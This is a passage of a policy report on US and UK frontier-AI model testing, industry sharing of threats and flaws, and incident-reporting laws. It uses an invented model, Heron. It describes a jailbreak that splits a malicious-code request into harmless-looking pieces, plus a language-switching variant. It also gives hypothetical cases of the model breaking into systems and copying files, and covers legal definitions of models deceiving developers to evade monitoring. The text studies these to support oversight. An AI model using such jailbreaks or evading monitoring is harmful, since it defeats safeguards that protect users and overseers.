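The White House has said little about why it won't publish the framework. An official told Axios that a document being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Supporters have a better argument for keeping the tests voluntary than for keeping the framework secret. The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* reports their view that a voluntary test running now is better than a mandatory one that arrives years late.

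The secrecy of the rules has drawn criticism from several political directions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology and called the decision to withhold them "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger regulation, said the rulebook doesn't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally wants less regulation, feared a de facto licensing system run in secret. Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill to put frontier AI under civilian oversight, said the work belongs in an agency where the public can see and question it. More than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the text, according to The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing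 AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that the White House had not done so.

Keeping some of the material secret makes sense. If the NSA published its hacking benchmarks, developers could train their models on the answers, and foreign agencies would learn which weaknesses worry the Americans. Jake Taylor, who set up the testing centre at NIST, disagrees at least in part. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he argues that testers should check powerful systems consistently against public safety benchmarks that people can interpret. One compromise would be to publish the subjects and the scoring method but keep the questions private, as examination boards do.

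The argument for keeping the procedure secret is much weaker. An enemy gains little from knowing how many days a review lasts, which office runs it or how long officials keep a company's data, but a small developer needs that information to decide whether to take part. Semafor pointed out before the August meeting that companies without a briefing would face a complicated choice about joining.

Secrecy also removes one of the pressures that could make a voluntary scheme work. As in Grossman's and Milgrom's models, people hold a company's silence against it only if they notice it. If the public doesn't know which models the NSA director has designated or which developers have submitted them, a bank choosing between two models can't avoid the one whose developer refused a test. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, similarly said that if companies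 or their government partners had dangerous capabilities, "we wouldn't know". The government could correct this by publishing a list of tested models without the results.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed a two-page White House accord with President Trump. According to Mascellino, the accord asks companies that train and deploy frontier models for four layers of control.

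The company first monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use. This includes making sure they don't break into other people's systems. An internal team then checks that the monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator examines the same controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the problems are fixed.

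If Heron tried a stolen password during training, the first layer should detect it. The internal team should notice if the alarm was switched off, the auditor should notice if the internal team was careless, and the board committee should notice if managers had ignored all three. Each layer addresses a failure that a large company is likely to have eventually. But all four report to people inside the company or hired by it, and none gives government testers access to a model.

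The accord also has no legal force and creates no new regulatory requirements, although it states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. ABC News reported that by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor this. A company that broke its promise might face embarrassment or perhaps a claim that it had misled customers, but it could not lose a licence, since it does not need one.

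The accord and the testing agreements don't cover the same companies. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISSI but is not among the accord's six signatories. Nvidia signed the accord, although it is best known for making the chips other developers use.

### Short access and missing volunteers

Time is the most obvious limit on what testers can find. Suppose one tester working for a week has a 20 percent chance of finding a particular flaw in Heron, and each attempt is independent. Four testers who have the model for four weeks have about a 97 percent chance of finding the flaw. With only one week, their chance falls to 59 percent. The true difference is probably larger, because testers spend much of the first week learning how a new model behaves and setting up their software.

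In this calculation, sixteen testers with one week do at least as well as four testers with four weeks. A body with more staff can therefore make up for some of the lost time, which is one reason CAISSI's small budget matters to the quality of its tests.

Testers need to find a flaw early enough for the developer to repair it before release. In the Heron example, the testers needed 14 days to find the trick, and the second repair came on day 27 of 30. With only two weeks of access, they would have found the trick on 19 March, the day the partners got the model. The developer could still delay the launch, but by then it would have told partners, and perhaps investors, the date.

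A longer testing period has drawbacks too. If rivals release a new model every two months, 30 days is half the time a product leads the field. Developers also worry that giving a government laboratory a copy creates another one that spies could steal. These are reasons to begin some tests earlier, on unfinished versions, and to use the last few weeks only to check what has changed. UK AISI's weekly work with OpenAI was closer to this approach than the August framework appears to be.

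Voluntary testing can also miss dangerous models, because a developer that suspects its model is dangerous has more to lose by taking part than one that expects a good result. Suppose ten developers are each about to release a model, and two of the models are dangerous. If only the developers of those two refuse testing, even excellent testers will find no dangerous models, and officials might conclude that the industry's models are safe.

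So far the best-known American developers have mostly volunteered for government testing. One person familiar with the framework told Axios that it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". That motive is fairly strong for a company that sells to federal agencies and needs permission to export its products, but it may be weaker for a new company with one good model and no government customers.

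### CAISSI and the White House

CAISSI belongs to the Commerce Department but has grown closer to the White House during 2026. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, Office of Science and Technology Policy head Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that the White House had recently asked CAISSI staff to report informally to one of its offices.

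The government says the change is meant to improve coordination. A White House official cited problems in working with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. Other defenders of the change think it could give CAISSI more prominence and perhaps more money. The coordination argument has some merit. A tester who finds a grave flaw in Heron needs to reach someone with authority within days, and a direct line to the national cyber director is quicker than a memo that passes through NIST and the commerce secretary.

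Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute the centre's findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told ABC News that she hoped to see nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. Officials could also exaggerate a finding to punish a company that has annoyed the president. Nobody has shown publicly that either has happened at CAISI.

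The arrangement is worrying because it is informal. A written reporting line could allow White House officials to read a finding but not change it, and set a deadline for sending it to the developer. If a CAISI scientist has only been asked to "report informally" and a superior wants milder wording, the scientist has no rule to cite. Developers might also hesitate to share confidential information, because they promised it to a technical agency and may not know who in the White House now sees it.

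Publication would make interference easier to detect, but CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why. The centre still publishes some work on methods, including draft guidance issued for comment on 24 November and announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using a model, such as the rise from 5 to 15 percent in the earlier example of novices in a laboratory. Such guidance can help developers run better trials, but it doesn't include real models' scores.

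Agencies have good reasons to withhold some test results. A report on an unrepaired flaw would help attackers, and a developer will not lend an unreleased model to an agency that may describe it to rivals. Both reasons weaken over time. Once the developer has released Heron and repaired the flaw, CAISSI could publish a summary that omits the method of attack, much as OpenAI did for ChatGPT Agent. A long halt to all such reports is hard to justify on security grounds alone.

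### Britain's access

UK AISI has more money than CAISI, but it tests models made mostly by foreign companies and has no legal power to require access to them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it this power would take legislation. Until 2026, the institute's main worry was whether developers would keep providing access voluntarily. In September, it became clear that the US government could also interrupt that access.

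The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. Politico first reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Cairncross, who heads that office, was also helping to manage the American testing centre.

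Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from UK AISI. It said only some US organisations could use the model, and it was working with the government to extend access to other partners at home and abroad. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute.

A senior American official gave Politico two reasons: the developers are American companies, and the government wanted to secure US systems before anyone shared the models with partners. The security argument has some force for a model that is very good at finding software flaws, because whoever has it first can find and fix their own flaws before others learn of them. An extra copy abroad also adds some risk of theft.

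But the argument is weak when applied to UK AISI. British and American hospitals, banks and government offices run much of the same software, so a flaw that UK AISI finds and reports helps to protect both countries. The two governments' testers had also worked together on the tests that led OpenAI and Anthropic to improve their security. If each team independently found 60 percent of a model's serious flaws, together they would find 84 percent. In practice their findings overlap somewhat more than this because they share methods, but a second team with different specialists should still find flaws that the first one missed.

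Testing in sequence also takes longer than testing in parallel. If American agencies used all 30 days that the June order allows, UK AISI would get Heron on 19 March at the earliest, together with the trusted partners. It would still have 28 days before public release. If a developer launched its model to partners and the public on the same day, UK AISI would have no time to test it before release.

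The administration soon changed its mind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, counting from the first news of the request to the news of its reversal. The actual interruption was longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story appeared.

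After the reversal, the institute's access still depends on the goodwill of a few companies, and it is now clear that it depends on the American government's too. A British law could require companies to submit models they want to sell in Britain, but a developer might respond by launching there later, and the American government could still object to the transfer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead suggest that UK AISI develop work that relies less on early access. Testers in several countries, including the United States, already use its free evaluation software, Inspect, so British methods can help test a new model even when the institute's own staff have to wait for access.

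## Sharing threats and weaknesses among companies and with government

When testers find a trick that defeats Heron's safeguards, Heron's developer can fix those safeguards, but the trick may also work on rivals' models, because developers build and train their models in similar ways and the models often share weaknesses. The main formal channel for sharing information about these weaknesses is an agreement that every member of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025.

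### What the Forum's agreement covers

OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Anthropic have tried sharing information about threats and weaknesses. The Frontier Model Forum restricted this sharing to its members, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, and in February 2026 it was still only planning a trial with outsiders. The six companies did not include xAI or Chinese developers such as Z.ai.

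Members can share information about weaknesses, threats and capabilities of concern. A weakness is a flaw in a frontier model or its safeguards, such as a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to ignore its safeguards). A threat is an attempt to break into a model or manipulate it, and members can share what they know about the attackers and their methods. A capability of concern is something a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make a chemical weapon or hacking into a power grid.

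The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses for shared information, all for safety or security. A company that receives a jailbreak from Heron's developer may use it to test its own model, improve its filters, look for attackers in its logs or train the model to refuse such requests. It may also use the information for safety research, internal policies, security checks and incident response plans. It may not use the jailbreak to persuade Heron's customers to switch.

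This restriction is hard to enforce for capabilities. If Heron's developer told the others about the 300 cooperating copies of Wren, their engineers couldn't forget that the method works, and a company that later sold a similar system could say it would have tried the idea anyway. Companies may therefore be least willing to share the findings that give the earliest warning.

The Forum spent about a year working out the scope and legal protections with its members' experts and lawyers. It has arrangements to keep the exchange confidential, protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. The online comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement is not public. Outsiders therefore don't know whether a company faces any penalty for misusing what it receives.

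### One finding, from discovery to repair

The Forum doesn't publish its working procedure, so the details of this example are invented. On 4 May a tester at Heron's developer finds that Heron will write malicious code if a user splits the request into ten harmless-looking pieces. She tries 50 such requests and 30 succeed.

Her job is to get Heron fixed, and nobody will blame her if a rival's model has the same weakness. The company shares the finding only because her manager asks, on 6 May, whether other developers should know about it. A lawyer removes customer data and a description of Heron's filters. On 8 May the company sends all 50 requests through the Forum's secure system, with a short explanation of why they work.

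On 11 May a second developer tries the requests on its own model, Egret, and 35 succeed. By 15 May its engineers have built a new filter that stops all but two. They have also found a variation that switches languages halfway through, and they send it to the first developer. The variation works on the repaired Heron, so the first developer also benefits from the exchange.

Egret's repair came 11 days after the discovery, and the first developer shared nothing for the first four. The 50 requests saved Egret's engineers a lot of time. With only a general warning that multi-part requests can defeat safeguards, they would have had to rediscover the trick before they could test a repair.

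A third member is busy with a launch and doesn't open the message until June. A developer outside the Forum never receives it, and neither does any government, because the agreement covers only exchanges between members.

### Results from the first year

In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols under their information-sharing agreement. They had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test sets for requests about biology and hacking that could serve good or bad purposes. Before the agreement, the Forum had helped notify researchers at other firms about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and about OpenAI's reports on misuse.

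The Forum says the exchange has improved its members' models, but it gives no figures. Outsiders can check who signed the agreement and what it covers, but not how many findings members have shared, how quickly they shared them, or whether one company supplied nearly all of them.

Independent researchers could measure some of this without the Forum's help. A researcher who finds a new jailbreak that works on all six members' models could report it privately to one of them, then try it on the other five every day. If it stops working on four of them within two weeks, the exchange is probably functioning. The researcher would need to repeat the test with several jailbreaks, because a developer might block one by chance while changing something else.

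The Forum could also publish the number of findings, the typical delay before they are shared and the percentage that led to a fix, none of which would help an attacker. Counting contributions would also help reduce free-riding. The Cyber Threat Alliance, for example, requires members to contribute a minimum amount of intelligence.

### Peer reviews at nuclear plants

American nuclear operators go beyond exchanging messages and help inspect one another's plants. In 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes employees of other operators. The team spends around two weeks watching people work, interviewing them and comparing what it sees with best practice elsewhere. It then grades the plant and discusses the results with its managers.

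The public doesn't see the grades, but the heads of the other companies do, and the industry's insurer considers them when it sets premiums. A poor grade therefore embarrasses a company among its peers and raises its premiums.

A visit can uncover problems that nobody at the plant knows about. Suppose Heron's monitoring system sends its alarms to an inbox that no one has opened since the person in charge left. The developer hasn't noticed this weakness, so it can't share it through the Forum. A visiting engineer who asked to see yesterday's alarms would find the problem in an afternoon.

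Such visits would be harder to arrange between AI developers. Most American electricity companies in 1979 were local monopolies that did not compete with each other for customers. An OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks at Anthropic would probably learn something about Anthropic's next model. Developers could limit visits to monitoring and security, or use reviewers who have agreed not to work for a competitor for a year.

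INPO also works alongside a regulator that can shut plants down. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with limited effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty, and INPO then pressed the company's board to change the management. No American agency has equivalent powers over frontier developers. Even with such a regulator, peer review can miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a hole roughly the size of a football into the reactor's steel lid, which neither INPO nor the commission had noticed.

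### What automated sharing taught the government

The largest American experiment in sharing threat information with companies is Automated Indicator Sharing, which the Department of Homeland Security launched in 2016 and CISA now runs. Participants' computers automatically exchange technical signs of an attack, such as internet addresses that hackers have used.

The department's inspector general reported in September 2024 that the number of participants had fallen from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and that the number of indicators they shared had fallen by 93 percent. Sharing fell much faster than membership partly because security concerns led a major federal contributor to stop sending data. A channel can therefore carry a lot of data while depending on a single source, which is another reason to ask the Forum who contributes.

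Quality was a problem even when volume was high. In 2022 the inspector general found that many indicators came with too little context to act on. A bank that receives only an internet address doesn't know whether criminals used it yesterday or gave it up last year, so blocking it might stop an attack or lock out a customer.

Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) handle this better because each serves one industry. Analysts at the financial sector's centre, which dates from 1999, know which software banks use, so they can tell members that an address belongs to a group now attacking payment systems and advise them which setting to change. Members can submit information anonymously, and colour labels show how widely recipients may share it. However, most of the evidence that these centres work comes from their own members, and nobody has run a fair comparison with the automated system.

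Sector centres can also lose their funding. In September 2025, CISA stopped funding the centre that serves state and local governments, and the centre began charging for membership. Small towns with no security staff probably need its warnings most, but they may be the first to decide they can't afford them.

### The planned AI sharing centre

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended an equivalent centre for AI, the AI-ISAC. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes its purpose as sharing information on AI-related cyber threats across critical infrastructure. The Department of Homeland Security was to lead it, together with CAISI and the national cyber director's office.

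The centre does not appear to have opened. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, called it an "ongoing policy dialogue" and didn't know when it would be ready, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). The government does not seem to have announced a launch since.

Its membership matters as much as its opening date. Egan and colleagues recommend including AI companies. If only banks, hospitals and power companies belong, they can warn one another that criminals are using Heron, but none of them can close the criminals' accounts.

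AI companies can voluntarily share security information with CISA through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which the agency works with private firms. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) explains the process. But cuts to the agency have made sharing harder. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) said partners no longer knew whom to share threat intelligence with.

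CISA has also been missing from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force. Experts told Geller (*As the White House touts its AI task force*, 2026) that the task force could struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without CISA.

### Gold Eagle

President Trump's June 2026 order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and infrastructure operators. The White House (2026) launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late.

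Gold Eagle is meant to handle the large number of software flaws that AI tools now find. Suppose 40 companies scan the same free software library with AI and all find the same flaw. The two volunteers who maintain the library would receive 40 reports. With Gold Eagle, the companies can send their findings to the clearinghouse, which checks that the flaw is real and merges the duplicates. A team of government and industry engineers then decides how urgent the flaw is and works on a repair. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported in July that the clearinghouse had begun accepting findings, but officials were still building a way to distribute them without leaks.

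The clearinghouse can't order anyone to fix a flaw, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes. At the launch, officials did not name the AI developers taking part, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). SC Media expected Anthropic to be among them because the company had promised officials advance access to its threat reports.

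Specialists in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) doubted that Gold Eagle could handle the volume of reports, which go through a platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, said the university's coordination centre has too few analysts for a programme of this size and thought reports might wait weeks or months. For example, if 1,000 reports arrived each week and the analysts could check 600, the backlog after ten weeks would be 4,000, or almost seven weeks' work. Automated sorting will help, but attackers can now turn some newly discovered flaws into working attacks within minutes.

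Hackers would also have reason to steal a database of unrepaired flaws. Moussouris asked why they would break into a thousand software projects if they could get everything in one place. The database's appeal to hackers depends on how much detail the clearinghouse keeps and for how long. For example, the clearinghouse could delete the method of attack once the maintainers have it and keep only a note that the flaw exists.

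Having the Treasury lead makes some sense, because large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws. But researchers and software companies have spent decades building relationships with CISA and the Carnegie Mellon centre, and have few with the Treasury. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that little is publicly known about which Treasury offices will do the work.

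Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, thinks the government should rebuild CISA and sees no need for a separate clearinghouse. Industry has its own projects for coordinating repairs, including IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, the Linux Foundation's Akrites and Chainguard's Athena. Dan Lorenc, who runs Chainguard, hopes the projects can work with Gold Eagle, but expects "some flowchart about who you tell in what order" for every flaw.

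That flowchart keeps changing. CERT/CC's *VINCE-NT Launching Soon* announced that CISA would open a new reporting platform on 17 September 2026, and that researchers would have to use it for every report to the agency after 17 November. A researcher following the instructions from August might now send an urgent finding to the wrong place.

Unlike private projects, the government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it can tell a water company which of 200 repairs to make first. Lorenc thinks government has a very important role in telling people about a flaw and what they can do about it. Moussouris wants the Treasury to record a baseline now so that it can later show whether Gold Eagle helped. Useful measures would be the days from a report to a repair, and from a repair to its installation.

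Gold Eagle also depends on the 2015 information-sharing law. A senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the law.

### How secret intelligence can reach a developer

Most of these channels carry information from companies or between them. Developers also need to know what governments have learned about people trying to misuse their models, but much of that information is secret.

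An agency can give security clearance to a few of a developer's employees, who then read the intelligence in a secure room with no phones or outside network access. If they want to test a model on secret questions, the room also needs computers powerful enough to run it. The hardest part is that cleared engineers can't tell their colleagues why they want to change a filter.

Agencies can ease this problem by writing a report in two parts, separated by a "tear line". Suppose the secret part above the line says that an informant inside a group saw it abandon a weapons project in March because it could not complete the fourth laboratory step. The part below the line says only that would-be attackers have trouble with that step. Heron's developer can then tighten its filter on questions about the step without learning anything about the informant.

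Removing the source from a warning also removes some useful detail. The developer can't tell whether the warning comes from one doubtful witness or ten reliable ones, so it doesn't know how many questions from honest students it should be willing to block. A cleared colleague who has read the full report could advise the developer on this without revealing the source, so the two methods work better together.

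Governments can share some knowledge without such precautions. A CSET blog post points out that agencies have long experience protecting secret facilities and can teach developers their methods even when they can't share particular intelligence. This would help developers stop foreign spies from stealing their models, which CSET thinks could take years of preparation.

### The proposed AI Threat Fusion Center

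Hersman wants a permanent organisation, the AI Threat Fusion Center, where government and companies would exchange secret information. It would combine intelligence with companies' findings, test models on classified questions and advise on whether publishing certain research would help attackers. It would begin with biological risks, because several channels already exist for sharing cyber threats. She bases the proposal on the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together analysts from different US intelligence agencies.

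Companies would give the centre suspicious patterns of use, dangerous requests and answers, findings about capabilities and signs of foreign targeting. They would not hand over proprietary information or logs that identify users. The centre would stay separate from foreign spying and domestic policing, and companies would help govern it.

Suppose one agency tells the centre that a group is looking for help with a certain laboratory step, and the centre asks developers to check for related requests. Heron's developer finds 12 accounts asking about the step, and another developer finds nine that use the same unusual wording. Neither company would have considered its own accounts significant, but together they suggest an organised effort. The centre can pass that conclusion to the agency and send both companies a safer description of what to block.

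CSET and the Center for a New American Security, where Egan and colleagues work, have proposed less drastic changes:

| Proposal | Where the exchange would happen | What it would carry | Could the government compel companies to share? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hersman | A new classified centre | Intelligence and companies' findings, beginning with biology | No; legal protection would encourage them |
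| CSET | The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the Frontier Model Forum or perhaps an AI-ISAC | Cyber threat intelligence and security advice | Not for this exchange, though a law could require other disclosures |
| Egan and colleagues | A stronger CAISI, and an AI-ISAC that includes AI companies | Test results and information about risks and incidents | Not at first; officials would prepare a mandatory plan in case voluntary sharing failed |

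CSET's approach could begin soonest because most of the organisations already exist, but none of them can easily share secret reports on biological weapons with AI engineers. Egan and colleagues more directly address the problem of companies that stop cooperating, as they expect voluntary sharing to become less reliable when companies lose more by being open. Hersman's centre would handle the most sensitive material, but it would have little to combine if the companies with the best evidence did not take part.

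### Another body, or another delay?

Whether a new organisation would help depends on the kind of information. The table shows where four findings would fit:

| Finding | Frontier Model Forum | Gold Eagle | Planned AI-ISAC | Proposed Threat Fusion Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trick that defeats Heron's safeguards | Yes | Unclear | Probably | If it exposes a grave danger |
| A flaw Heron finds in a water company's software | No | Yes | Probably | Not a priority |
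| Heron's help with a step towards a biological weapon | Yes, among members | No | No | Yes |
| Secret intelligence on where real groups fail at that step | No | No | No | Yes |

There are already more places to report the software flaw than necessary, including the three industry projects, and another organisation would mostly add to the confusion. The biological findings have no shared channel that reaches both governments and all the leading developers. CAISI's agreements allow classified tests, and Anthropic works with the National Nuclear Security Administration on nuclear risks, but each of these arrangements connects the government to one company, so other developers don't automatically learn what that company was told.

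Hersman's case is therefore strongest for biology, chemistry and nuclear weapons. She argues that existing organisations lack the necessary combination of legal powers, secure computers and cleared staff. The main argument against a new centre is that it would compete with the government's existing testing centre for scarce experts. Placing a small team inside an agency that already has secure rooms would cost less and could probably start sooner, though companies might trust it less than a centre they help to govern.

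Warnings also take longer to act on when they pass through organisations one at a time. Suppose Heron's developer discovers a biological danger 14 days before its partners get the model. If the warning passes through four organisations in turn and each takes three days, the process takes 12 days. If the developer sends it to all four at once, they can all deal with it within three days. A new centre adds little delay if it only receives a copy of the warning, but a lot if everyone else must wait for its approval.

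Hersman suggests rehearsing such cases with officials and developers before settling the design. They could send a made-up warning through the system and record how long it takes to reach an engineer who can change a filter. If it takes 12 days, they will know which steps to remove before a real warning arrives.

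## Reporting incidents and near misses

Members of a sharing arrangement choose what to send, but incident-reporting rules limit that choice. California, New York and the European Union have written such rules for frontier developers. The US federal government has only voluntary guidance and a demand from the White House.

### The rules in California, New York and the EU

California's SB 53, which also requires summaries of internal-use assessments, took effect on 1 January 2026. The law's text, archived online in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which does not require harm, is a model deceiving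 its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering an incident. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report to the office need only give the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use.

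New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that the final Act borrows California's definition. An earlier version used a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

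The EU AI Act has two sets of rules for reporting incidents. Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, and a voluntary Code of Practice details the reporting duty for companies that sign it. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that helps decide whom to hire. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment.

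| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Article 55 and Code | EU Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Providers of high-risk systems |
| What counts | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | Serious incidents, including theft of a model's weights under the Code | Serious incidents |
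| To whom | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | National authorities, or the AI Office for some providers |
| How fast | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others |
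| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Administrative fines |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No; from 1 January 2027 | Yes | Doubtful |

The doubt about Article 73 comes from the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 EU law that amended the AI Act. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, so Article 73 may have little to cover yet. The Omnibus also lets some providers report to the AI Office instead of national authorities, with the same deadlines, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026).

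The American penalties are small relative to the revenue of the companies most likely to pay them. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $1 million in California and $600 million in the EU. New York originally set its maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The insurance publisher IRMI notes that people harmed in an incident can't use the RAISE Act to sue the developer. California requires a developer with a very capable model but revenue below $500 million to report incidents, but sets no fine for failing to do so.

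The deadlines are also less strict than they look. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes at least three clocks in an AI incident. Heron, the invented model, copied files from another company's server on 19 January, and its developer found the traces on 2 February. If the event had qualified under California's law, which counts the deadline from discovery, the developer could have waited until 17 February to report it, 29 days after it happened. If poor monitoring had delayed the discovery until April, the developer could have reported it in April and still met the deadline.

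New York's 72-hour reporting period may start even later. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, described it as starting when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. On that reading, a developer that spends three weeks deciding whether an event qualifies would still have three days to report it. A rule could prevent this by starting the period when staff have good reason to suspect an incident.

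Officials may struggle to tell whether a company has reported everything it should. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on journalists, insiders and the attorney general's suspicions. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is also unclear what will happen after a report is made.

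The public can't yet judge how the law is working. The news site CalMatters (2025) reported that people cannot obtain incident reports through public-records requests. The emergency office must publish anonymised totals each year, with the first due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A November index of national AI safeguards, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), sensibly treats a legal duty to report and published records of incidents handled as separate criteria. California has the legal duty but has not yet published any such records.

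### The gap in federal law

No federal law generally requires AI companies to report dangerous behaviour when they discover it (Merken and Scarcella, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, September 2026). Other laws cover some of the consequences. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when certain personal information leaks.

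If the files that Heron copied contained patients' names and medical records, somebody would probably have to notify the patients, but the same behavior might create no duty to tell anyone if the files contained only engineering drawings.

Several proposals in Congress would change this. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require reports of dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". A Senate measure reported on 24 September would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill that month (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

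Senate negotiators were also discussing a broader duty of care, which would require companies to show that they were taking reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). This duty would not in itself require companies to report incidents, and the draft would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). If Congress passed such a law without its own incident-reporting rule, federal and state officials might hear about fewer incidents than California does now. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

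The White House has acted without legislation. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a disclosure process. Hoefer's account mentions no statute requiring disclosure. The day after the task force's first formal meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published guidance that lists notifying the government among its practices, all of which are voluntary.

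California's law could give federal guidance more force. The emergency office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to or stricter than the state's, and a developer may then choose to follow it instead of the state's rule. A developer that makes this choice and then fails to meet the federal standard breaks California law. A sufficiently strict version of Michael's process could therefore become binding on some companies even if Congress does nothing.

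### What the definitions leave out

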